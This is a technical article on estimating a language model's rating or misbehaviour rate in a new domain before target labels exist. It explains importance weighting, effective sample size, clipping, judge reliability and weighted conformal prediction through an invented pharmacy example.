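# Estimating how an aligned language model will behave in a new domain before collecting labels there

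## What is being estimated, and from what data

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. It is used in advertising, search, recommendation and medicine, where trying a new rule on real people can be slow or harmful. The same problem arises with language models. An organisation has human ratings of a model's answers to one kind of request (the source domain) and plans to use that model, or its successor, on another kind (the target domain), which has no ratings yet. It wants to know how good the answers will be, or how often the model will misbehave, before it pays for new ratings or deploys the model there.

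Most assistants now in use have gone through preference tuning. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then have it write two answers to the same request, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. In reward-based methods, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers train the assistant to produce answers that score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs without a reward model. Either way, the training objective is an average over the requests in the preference data, and it affects answers to other requests only through the network's generalisation.

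How well preference tuning generalises varies too much for any fixed reduction of the old domain's score to fit every case. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used DPO to tune Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. A language model standing in for human raters preferred the tuned model's summaries to reference summaries 89.87% of the time on Reddit posts and 58.09% of the time on news articles. Before tuning, the rates were 44.97% and 15.96%, so tuning raised both but left the gap about the same. The gap was under four points with another training method, GRPO, and with a third, PPO, the model scored about 15 points higher on news than on Reddit. Between engineering questions and cooking questions, nearly all the gaps were within about eight points.

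### The target quantity

The quantity of interest is the average human rating over the target domain's requests and the model's own answers to them:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $q$ is the distribution of requests in the target domain. The model is represented by a policy $\pi$, which gives each possible answer $y$ a probability, given the request. The rating that the answer would earn is $r(x,y)$, averaged over raters where they disagree. If $r$ is 1 for an answer that shows a named misbehaviour, such as an invented drug interaction, and 0 otherwise, then $V$ is the rate of that misbehaviour. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) defines the same quantity, $V$, for a newer model's answers, with the mix of requests held fixed.

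The formula doesn't specify who the raters are. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) includes the rater's age, gender, location and expertise in the data, alongside the request and the answer. Its example is a healthcare chatbot whose users are older and mostly female, while the crowdworkers who rated it are younger and better educated than the general population. An average over the crowdworkers is a different quantity from an average over the users, so a team has to say which it wants. It may also want the average for a subgroup, such as high-risk requests, because that average can be bad even when the overall one is good.

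Some studies use other ratings. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's value as the probability that a person, shown several of its answers, prefers the one the model put first. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats estimating a model's score and ranking models as two uses with separate requirements. An error that inflates every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but it can lead to a wrong decision when the decision depends on a threshold, such as releasing a model only if at least 80% of its answers are acceptable.

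### A running example

Suppose people have rated an assistant on general chat, and a pharmacy now wants to use it. Requests fall into three kinds: everyday, technical and dosing. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of source | Share of target | Acceptable answers | Part of source average | Part of target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.180 |
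| Technical | 25% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Dosing | 5% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | **0.855** | **0.730** |

The same model is used in both places and does equally well on each kind of request, but the mix of requests differs. That difference alone lowers the share of acceptable answers from 0.855 in the source data to 0.73 at the pharmacy, which raises the failure rate from 14.5% to 27%. Dosing requests account for more than half of the failures at the pharmacy, but only about 50 of every 1,000 ratings in the source data concern dosing. The team deciding about the launch needs the pharmacy average of 0.73 but knows only the source average.

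### Three ways a new domain can differ

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, write the distribution of such data as a product of three factors. In the terms used here, these factors, which can change independently, are the distribution of requests $p(x)$, the old model's distribution of answers to a given request $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and the distribution of raters' judgments of those answers.

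- **Request shift** (covariate shift in the statistical literature) is a change in the mix of requests, from $p$ to $q$. The pharmacy receives six times the share of dosing questions.
- **Answer shift** is a change in the answers to the same requests, from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$. The developer updates the model before the launch, and the new version gives longer and more hedged replies to the same dosing question.
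- **Rating shift** (concept drift) is a change in the rating that the same answer to the same request would earn. A chat rater accepts "twice a day with food is normal". A pharmacist rejects the same words because they leave out the maximum daily dose.

Kato and colleagues allow the requests and answers to shift between domains but assume that the way a given answer is rated does not. That assumption can fail even between neighbouring domains. When Karouzos and colleagues moved models from engineering questions to cooking questions, they noticed cooking answers written in the style of an engineer, about heat and fat as physical processes. Their ordinary judge, a language model, rated such answers as helpful. When they instructed the judge to penalise answers that broke with cooks' conventions, the win rate of the DPO model that had seen only engineering data fell from 61.45% to 57.62%, while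 that of a DPO model trained on synthetic cooking preferences rose from 75.52% to 79.00%. No human rated these answers, so the sizes of the changes are weak evidence of how people would rate them. But a change of standard that moves two models' scores in opposite directions can distort a comparison between the models as well as their individual scores.

An analyst can see that the data have changed without knowing which factor changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, or because a faulty database join fills their activity with zeros. The two causes can look alike in the logs. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by reweighting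 old labelled customers to match the new records. Where customers really had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01. Where the join had failed, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed.

An assistant's logs could have a similar problem. If the pharmacy's system stored only the last message of each conversation, "how much can I take?" would look like the same request every time, even though a good answer after a question about paracetamol is a bad one after a question about warfarin. An apparent change in the mix of requests would then be a rating shift for anyone working from those logs.

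### Judges and reward models

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so most of the estimators use a cheap substitute that can score any number of answers. Two kinds are common.

A reward model is a network that learns from pairs of answers. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the usual account, in which each answer has a fixed but unknown human reward and the learned model stands in for it. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

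$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y^+) - r^*(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two answers to the same request enters the formula. Add five points to the score of every answer about dosing, and every predicted preference stays as it was. The preference data therefore do not fix how scores on dosing requests compare with scores on everyday ones. A fall in the average reward between general chat and the pharmacy may say nothing about quality, and it certainly does not convert into a share of acceptable answers without further work.

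A judge, in the narrower sense, is a general language model instructed to score an answer or choose between two. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that the practice has spread widely because human evaluation is hard to scale, while research on whether the scores can be trusted has lagged behind. Better models make better judges, but the order of the answers can still affect their verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that two judges in production use gave nearly the same scores on repeated runs but were severely biased towards one position, so a highly repeatable judge can make the same error each time. Judges also moved by up to 14 places in its ranking from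 one benchmark to another, which suggests that a judge validated on chat may be less reliable in a pharmacy.

For estimation, a judge's score is evidence about the human rating. Landesberg and Narayan use a small labelled sample to fit a curve that predicts trusted labels from judge scores, then apply the curve to the rest of the data. This works for a new domain or a new model only if the curve's average error stays the same there, a condition known as transport. The condition can fail even when the requests are identical, because a new model may write in a style that the judge overrates.

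### Four data situations

What a team can compute depends on what it has from the target, besides the rated answers from the source.

| Situation | What else the team has | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old logs only | The new model's probability for each old answer | A weighted average of old ratings, valid for the old mix of requests |
| Target requests, no new answers | Unrated requests from the target | A weighted average of old ratings, an average of predicted ratings, or a combination, for the new mix |
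| Target requests with fresh answers | Unrated requests and the model's answers to them | An average of judge scores or other predictions, with or without a correction from the source ratings |
| No target requests | Nothing | No estimate of $V$ without a guess at the requests |

In the classical case, the team has only old logs, in which people rated one model's answers, and wants to use those ratings to judge another model. Bhargava and colleagues reweight each old rating by how much more likely the new model is than the old one to give that answer. This method makes no assumption about what raters like, but it requires the new model's probability for every old answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that these probabilities are often unavailable for models that users can reach only through a company's interface. A team that can run the new model on the old requests can also use the direct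 method, which averages predicted ratings without weights, or the doubly robust estimator, which adds a weighted correction to that average. None of these methods accounts for a change in the requests.

The target domain may supply requests but no answers from the model. The pharmacy, for example, might hand over a month of customers' questions before anyone has put them to the assistant. Kato and colleagues combine such requests with past requests, actions and outcomes, where an action here is the model's answer. They multiply a weight for the request by a weight for the action, and add predicted outcomes for the new requests. When the choice is among a handful of advertisements, the prediction can average over every possible action. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the prediction has to use either the request alone or sampled answers. The request alone is enough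 in the running example, because the model has not changed and the source data give an acceptance rate for each kind of request.

**Target requests with fresh answers.** Researchers developed off-policy evaluation for policies they could not try out. Landesberg and Narayan observe that language models reverse the usual costs, because generating an answer is cheap and grading it is expensive. A team with target requests can normally obtain the candidate model's answers too, so it doesn't need weights to account for the change of model. It can average a judge's scores over the new answers. It can also add the judge's average error on the rated source answers, which is called prediction-powered inference. Xiang and colleagues show that this correction is biased when the judge errs differently in the target. Doubly robust estimators weight the source errors so that they resemble the target's.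 Replaying old conversations through a candidate model also fits this case if those conversations resemble the coming use.

**Without requests from the target domain**, more source data do not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem that, when learning a classifier, no amount of labelled source data makes up for the lack of a sample from the target. In the example, the chat ratings supply the three acceptance rates but not the shares of 20, 50 and 30%. A manager who guesses 40, 50 and 10% instead will get an estimate of 0.81, and could not detect the error from any quantity of chat ratings. Simulated requests are a more detailed guess of the same sort.

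### What every label-free estimate assumes

Write $r_S$ for the average rating of a given answer by the source's standards and $r_T$ for its average rating by the target's. The team wants an average of $r_T$ and has data only on $r_S$. Every estimator in the table makes the same substitution:

$$V = \sum_x q(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_T(x,y) \;=\; \sum_x q(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_S(x,y)$$

The second equality holds if ratings are stable, meaning that the same answer to the same request earns the same average rating in both domains. Guerdan and colleagues add that this is plausible only if the data record enough detail. If experts and laypeople rate differently, and the data do not record which raters were experts, a change in the proportion of experts looks like a change in standards.

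The second assumption, overlap, is that whatever occurs in the target also occurs often enough in the source. It is needed because stability does not help with answers that are missing from the source data. Kato and colleagues express overlap as a limit on how much more likely any request or answer can be in the target than in the source. If the chat data had included no dosing questions, which make up 30% of the pharmacy's requests, the acceptance rate for those questions could have been anything from 0 to 1, and the data would have given only bounds on $V$.

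Even with stable ratings and good overlap, a finite sample leaves gaps. Real requests rarely repeat word for word, so the team can't simply tabulate them as it could with three kinds of request, and needs a model to generalize from rated requests to new ones. Reweighting alone needs correct weights, the direct method needs correct predicted ratings, and a doubly robust estimator needs only one of the two to be correct. For valid confidence intervals, Guerdan and colleagues require the product of the two errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of target examples, so a good model of one kind can make up for a mediocre model of the other.

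Missing ratings can bias the source average, even without any shift, if the people who drop out would have rated differently or if raters skip the most sensitive answers. In DICES, a public set of safety ratings of conversations, the organisers excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks. In PRISM, a similar collection, 104 of 1,500 participants completed the opening survey but rated nothing. Guerdan and colleagues correct for the dropout that the recorded characteristics can explain.

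A small change to the running example shows why the assumptions are indispensable. Let the pharmacy's raters be as lenient about dosing answers as the chat raters in one world, and much stricter in another:

- Lenient world, 50% of dosing answers acceptable: $V = 0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.50 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.73$
- Strict world, 10% of dosing answers acceptable: $V = 0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.50 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.61$

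The source ratings, the target requests and the model's answers are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both. That estimate must be off by at least 0.06 in one of them, even with a million more unrated requests.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, one can identify a classifier's accuracy in the target only if one's assumptions determine how labels depend on inputs there. They also give a case in which two standard assumptions fit the data perfectly but lead to different error rates. One assumption is that the probability of each label for a given input is the same in source and target, and the other is that the distribution of inputs for each label is the same. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives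 a similar example, in which source and target differ only in how inputs are labelled.

Estimation can still work well where its assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data. They then use the share of target examples above the same threshold as their estimate of target accuracy. On image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but their own theorem implies that it fails on some shifts.

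It is hard to know which case applies. The team can use unrated requests to check whether the source data contain anything similar, but not whether pharmacists and chat raters agree. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) makes the general point that nobody can verify an assumption about how labels relate across domains without labels from the target. Until the pharmacy has some, the team can at least work out how much stricter its raters would have to be to change the decision, a form of sensitivity analysis that clinical researchers use. In the example, if the bar for launch were 0.70, the decision would change if they accepted 40% of dosing answers instead of 50%.

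## Reweighting rated examples to match the new requests

When only the mix of requests changes, as in the pharmacy example, the old ratings cover the right kinds of request but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by giving a rating more weight when its request is more common in the target domain than in the source data, and less weight when it is less common.

Write $r(x)$ for the average rating that the model's answers to request $x$ earn, $p$ for the source distribution of requests and $q$ for the target distribution. Then

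$$\begin{aligned} V &= \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) \\ &= \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[\,w(x)\,r(x)\,], \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \end{aligned}$$

The second line divides by $p(x)$, which is why the identity needs overlap. It ends in an average over source requests, which we can estimate from the rated examples. Both lines use the same function $r$, so the identity also needs stable ratings. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the same identity for the average error of a judge's scores.

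The method comes from statistical work on covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits it to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who in 2000 proposed weighting the log-likelihood when fitting a model to one population for use in another. In 2007 Masashi Sugiyama, Matthias Krauledat and Klaus-Robert Müller applied the weights to cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on held-out examples. This is closer to the pharmacy's problem, because the team wants to measure a model, not refit it. Landesberg and Narayan cite both the 2000 and 2007 papers.

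In the running example, each weight is a target share divided by a source share:

| Kind of request | Ratings per 1,000 | Weight | Total weight | Total weight, capped at 3 | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 700 | 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.286 | 200 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Technical | 250 | 0.50 / 0.25 = 2 | 500 | 500 | 0.80 |
| Dosing | 50 | 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 850 | |

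The weighted average is (200 × 0.90 + 500 × 0.80 + 300 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.73, the pharmacy's true figure. The team attaches a weight to each rating and averages, so it never has to work out an acceptance rate for each kind of request.

### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Fifty dosing ratings now carry 30% of the total weight, so a few unlucky ones can move the result. To measure the loss, suppose that every rating has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weighted average is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ ratings has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size:

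$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the sum of squared weights is 57 + 1,000 + 1,800 = 2,857, so the ESS is 1,000² / 2,857, or 350. The dosing ratings are only 5% of the data but account for 63% of that sum, so if the team wants to raise the ESS, it should collect more dosing ratings first.

The assumption of equal variance makes 350 slightly optimistic here. Raters accept half of the dosing answers, so those ratings vary the most, and they also have the largest weights. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.027. A random sample of 350 ratings from the pharmacy would give 0.024, and 1,000 would give 0.014.

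Some studies publish such diagnostics with their estimates. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports the median weight, the largest weight and the ESS for two source samples of US income data that differ from the target in age. The largest weights were 4.7 and 3.5, and the ESS was 75% and 79% of the sample size, compared with 35% in the pharmacy example. The mean weights on held-out data were 1.056 and 1.032. True weights average exactly 1 over the source, because $\sum_x p(x)w(x) = \sum_x q(x) = 1$, so a mean far from 1 suggests that the weights are badly estimated.

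### Normalising and clipping

The weights in any one sample rarely average exactly 1, even when they are all correct. Suppose the 1,000 ratings happen to include 60 on dosing and 690 on everyday requests. The total weight is then 1,057. Dividing the weighted sum by 1,000 gives 0.757, and dividing it by the total weight gives 0.716, which is closer to 0.73. Dividing by the total weight is called self-normalising, and for samples of this size it cuts the standard error from 0.035 to 0.027. It adds a small bias that vanishes as the sample grows, and it keeps the estimate of a proportion between 0 and 1. The weights also need to be right only up to a constant factor.

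Clipping, or capping the largest weights, limits the influence of single ratings but introduces a bias that more data won't remove. If the team caps the weights at 3, each dosing rating counts half as much as it should, and the normalised estimate becomes (180 + 400 + 75) / 850 = 0.77. This is too high because the model does worst on dosing requests, which now make up only 18% of the weighted data, compared with 30% of the pharmacy's requests. The model would therefore pass a launch threshold of 0.75 that it would fail with the correct weights.

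Clipping raises the ESS from 350 to about 480 and lowers the standard error from 0.027 to 0.021. With 1,000 ratings, it still makes the estimate worse, because the bias of 0.04 is larger than either standard error. With 100 ratings, only about five of them on dosing, clipping is slightly better, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.077, compared with 0.085 without the cap. A team that clips can recompute the estimate at several caps. If the estimate keeps falling as the cap rises, as it would here, the rare requests are also the ones the model handles badly.

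### Getting weights for text

One way to handle free text is to sort the requests into a few groups, such as the three kinds above, and count the requests in each. Leest and colleagues note that weights can come from slices of the data chosen for being relevant to the model's errors, which avoids estimating a ratio over every feature. The alternatives below start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers.

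**A classifier's odds.** The most common approach trains a classifier to tell target requests from source requests. Let $c(z)$ be the probability it gives that a request with embedding $z$ comes from the target, and let $m_s$ and $m_t$ be the numbers of source and target requests in its training data. By Bayes' rule,

$$w(z) = \frac{m_s}{m_t}\cdot\frac{c(z)}{1-c(z)}$$

Suppose the team trains the classifier on 1,000 source requests, 50 of them about dosing, and 500 pharmacy requests, 150 of them about dosing. An accurate classifier gives a dosing request a probability of 150/200, or 0.75, of coming from the pharmacy. The odds are therefore 3, and multiplying them by 1,000/500 gives the correct weight of 6. Training the classifier requires no ratings, but its probabilities have to be accurate as well as its rankings. At high probabilities, even a small error can change the weight a lot, and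 going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the odds from 49 to 99.

**The Riesz loss** avoids the division. It trains a function $\beta$ to equal the weights by minimising the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\beta(x)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\beta(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[(\beta(x)-w(x))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)^2]$$

The two sides are equal because the importance-weighting identity turns $\mathbb{E}_q[\beta]$ into $\mathbb{E}_p[w\beta]$. The last term does not depend on $\beta$, so the minimum is at $\beta = w$, yet computing the left-hand side does not require knowing $w$. In the pharmacy example, constant weights of 1 give a loss of −1, and the true weights give −2.86.

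Guerdan and colleagues use a version that also corrects for ratings that people failed to complete. It counts only completed ratings in the first average, and minimizing it gives the request-and-rater weight divided by the probability of completion. This avoids estimating those two quantities separately and then dividing, which can give very unstable results on text. They used embeddings from MiniLM, a small sentence model, and cut them to 15 dimensions. Results stayed stable with 12 or more.

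**Entropic projection** gives up on recovering the full ratio. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose a list of statistics $\Phi$ and look for the weights that make the source match the target on them while staying as close as possible to the original data. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. There is a unique solution of the form

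$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\xi\cdot\Phi(x_j))}$$

with one number in $\xi$ to fit for each statistic. Staying close to the source keeps the weights even, and so keeps the ESS high. If $\Phi$ records which of the three kinds a request belongs to, the method returns the pharmacy weights of 0.286, 2 and 6, apart from a constant factor.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on which statistics are matched. Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which the target has half its values at −2 and half at +2, and the reweighted source has half at −1 and half at +1, so the means match even though the distributions share no values. Matching works when the chosen statistics capture what drives the model's errors, for instance when only the share of one subgroup changes and the error rates inside and outside it stay roughly constant. In their experiments, they matched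 ten-bin histograms of every feature and of the model's prediction, and estimated target error 30 to 70% better than earlier methods. They designed the method for tabular data, where each feature has a meaning. To use it on requests, a team would first have to label them with attributes such as topic, length or the presence of a drug name.

### Why more detail can hurt

A richer embedding leaves fewer differences between the domains uncorrected, but it also lets the classifier use differences that don't affect the ratings. Suppose half of the pharmacy's customers open with a greeting, compared with 5% of chat users, whatever they ask about, and greetings don't affect answer quality. A classifier that uses greetings multiplies the weight of every greeted request by 10 and roughly halves the rest. The weighted average still estimates the same value, 0.73, but the ESS falls from 350 to under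 70.

By the identity, if ratings depend on a request only through some summary $z$, such as its kind, then weights based on $z$ are enough. Each of these weights is the average of the detailed weights over the source requests that share that $z$. Averages vary less than the numbers they average, so the coarser weights never have a lower ESS in expectation. But the estimate can be biased if the summary leaves out something that affects the ratings. For example, the pharmacy's dosing questions might be mostly about children, and chat's mostly about adults. If the model did worse on children's doses, weights by kind would then overestimate its performance at the pharmacy.

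If the classifier separates the domains perfectly, every source request gets a probability near 0 of coming from the target, and the odds no longer show which source requests are most like the pharmacy's. Afrin and Shihab had this problem when they moved judges between eight tasks, including mathematics, summarising and code. They wanted to correct the judges' stated probabilities that an answer was right with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes. Fixed rules or unit tests decided most of the outcomes, and no human rated the answers. Their classifier used only words and word pairs from the questions, and its median AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random target question above a random source question, was 1.0.

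After clipping, the weights were almost equal, with a median ESS of 23.9 out of 24. Weighted and unweighted scaling had the same Brier score (the average squared error of a probability), 0.362. The ESS was high because the weights made almost no correction, so a team should check the classifier's AUROC before treating a high ESS as reassuring.

A faulty program could have produced the same result, so Afrin and Shihab also built a case in which weighting should help if the code was correct. They created overlapping samples that differed in the distribution of the judge's score, a single number. Estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 with unweighted scaling to 0.256, and the true weights gave 0.257. The method therefore worked when the domains overlapped in the features it used. On the real tasks, 16 labelled examples from the target improved the judges' probabilities more than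 weighting did.

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* calls the problem information overload and proposes Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI) to address it. RoWCI reduces each input to a small structured state that explains the judge's errors, then computes weights from that state instead of from the text. The guarantee then holds only if the state captures everything that changes the relation between judge and label.

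Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) adapt RoWCI in *Range-GRPO* to train a model on unrated requests. A frozen judge extracts the state, a scorer fitted on labelled data predicts the reward, and a classifier reweights the scorer's past errors to set the width of an interval around each prediction. They refit the classifier at every training step because the model's answers keep drifting away from the labelled ones. The trained models had higher average accuracy than those from the other semi-supervised methods they tried, by 7.0% in relative terms on benchmarks outside the training distribution. This accuracy is only indirect evidence that the intervals were right.

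### How embedding-based weights have performed

The most direct test of reweighting for average scores comes from code generation. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) predicted four CodeLlama models' scores on a new benchmark from their scores on an old one. The method embeds the prompts, fits one density model to the old prompts and another to the new, and weights the old scores by the ratio of the two densities, with clipping and normalising. Over nine benchmarks and about 8,000 evaluation points, the average absolute error was 1.1% for code-correctness scores and 2.15% for pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt. However, all nine benchmarks concern code, so the shift was narrower than one from chat to pharmacy requests. The method also assumes that the scoring rule stays the same, which would be false if the new benchmark had stricter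 tests.

Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (*Fisher Random Walk*, 2025) estimated which of two models people would prefer on one topic and used importance weights to apply the estimate to another. They reduced the embeddings to six principal components before estimating the weights. Using preferences on clinical-knowledge questions, they got an estimate for college medicine close to the direct estimate, though few pairs of subjects are so similar. On conversational data, Guerdan and colleagues found plain importance weighting less accurate than no weighting.

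Most other tests concern conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put a range or a set of labels around each new prediction. For a multiple-choice question, it keeps every option that scores within a cutoff, chosen so that the right option was kept for, say, 90% of labelled calibration questions. The same rate holds for new questions if they come from the same distribution. The weighted version computes the cutoff from reweighted calibration questions. These tests measure the reliability of individual predictions, not of an average such as $V$, but they depend on the same weights.

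Without weights, the guarantee can fail. *SCOPE* (2026) set a threshold on a judge's confidence to keep the error rate of its accepted verdicts at 10%. When the threshold was set on an easier benchmark and used on a harder one, the error rate reached 20%. In the opposite case, the error rate was 3.5% to 6.7%, because the threshold was stricter than necessary. The threshold transferred well between two benchmarks of similar difficulty.

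Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested classifier-based weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used 16 open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. For several models, standard conformal sets missed the 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised every model's median coverage, mostly on the pairs where the standard method had fallen short, and made the sets modestly larger. Results were similar across three embedding models and three kinds of classifier. The subjects shared one question format and had about 600 questions each, which may be why weights helped here but not in Afrin and Shihab's transfers, which had 24 source questions per task.

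Lin and colleagues had to modify weighted conformal prediction to get useful sets. The standard method reserves some weight for the new question, as if its error were infinite, and under a large shift that weight can be so large relative to the rest that the set includes every option. They replaced the new question's weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions, and they prove that the reserved share then lies between $1/(\text{ESS}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{\text{ESS}}+1)$. The share is between 0.3% and 5% with an ESS of 350, and between 9% and 24% with an ESS of 10. Once the share passes 10%, a set with a 90% target has to contain every option.

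Reweighting also helped in a medical test. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) put mostly easy questions in the calibration data and mostly questions that invite false claims in the test data. Resampling the calibration questions according to estimated weights brought coverage closer to the target in the groups where it had been off, and the system kept about as many claims as before. The shift was artificial, and the procedure for labelling claims did not change.

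*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of ways to compute weights for judges. Each set contains "correct", "incorrect" or both, and a set with both labels amounts to an abstention. The paper tests 336 constructed transfers, in which the mix of three known groups changes by a known amount, and 336 natural transfers, which move eight judges between seven tasks and use three groups that a clustering algorithm found in the text. The CS-WCP method uses the groups' shares, allows for the uncertainty in counting them, and keeps a label if at least one plausible choice of weights would keep it. A failure in the table is a transfer with coverage below the 90% target.

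| Source of weights | Constructed: coverage | Failures | Labels per set | Natural: coverage | Failures | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Classifier's odds | 95.7% | 38 | 1.66 | 90.0% | 112 | 1.65 |
| Shares of three groups | 96.4% | 28 | 1.70 | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 |
| Shares with uncertainty (CS-WCP) | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

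On the natural transfers, using three coarse groups preserved coverage much better than using the classifier, which is consistent with the argument about excess detail. But the methods that preserved coverage better also abstained more often. On the constructed transfers, Shihab and Afrin nearly matched CS-WCP without weights by raising the coverage target from 90% to 92.5%, which left 16 failures at the same set size. Most of the improvement on those transfers came from caution, and CS-WCP gave a single label for only about a quarter of the answers.

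## Reweighting one model's answers to evaluate another

Importance weights can also correct for answer shift, as when the developer updates the pharmacy assistant after people have rated its answers. The team weights each old answer by how much likelier the new model is to give it:

$$W(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}, \qquad \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,W(x,y)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

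The old model's probability cancels, which leaves the new model's average rating on request $x$.

In the running example, raters accept half of the old model's dosing answers. Suppose it gives only two kinds of answer. 80% state the dose alone, and raters accept 40% of those. The other 20% add a warning about the daily maximum, and raters accept 90% of those. The new model adds the warning 70% of the time. The weights are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 without the warning and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 with it, so the weighted acceptance rate is 0.80 × 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 3.5 × 0.90 = 0.75.

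The team also corrects for the pharmacy's mix of requests by multiplying the two weights, so a dosing answer with a warning has a weight of 6 × 3.5 = 21. If the new model handles other requests as before, the estimate for the pharmacy rises from 0.73 to 0.805, but the effective sample size for the 1,000 ratings falls from 350 to 176.

### Why long answers break the weights

A language model has far more than two possible answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. The weight is therefore a product too:

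$$W(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $T$ is the length of the answer. Small differences at each token accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a variance of 0.01, so that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10%, and suppose the tokens are independent. The log-weight of the answer is then roughly normal, with variance $v = 0.01\,T$. The weights must average 1 over the old model's answers, which puts the mean log-weight at $-v/2$ and makes $\mathbb{E}[W^2] = e^{v}$. The share of the sample that remains effective is

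$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n}\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[W]^2}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}=e^{-v}=e^{-0.01\,T}$$

The effective sample size is then 61% of the number of ratings for 50-token answers and 0.7% for 500-token answers, so a thousand ratings of 500-token answers are worth about seven. Real tokens are also not independent. If the new model prefers a different style, many of its ratios will move in the same direction, and the variance will grow faster than the length.

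The ESS computed from an actual sample can be much higher than this. At 500 tokens the median weight is only 0.08, and a few very large weights bring the average up to 1. A sample that misses them has fairly even weights and a misleadingly high ESS. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against judging convergence by a variance estimated from the same sample.

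### How many ratings it takes

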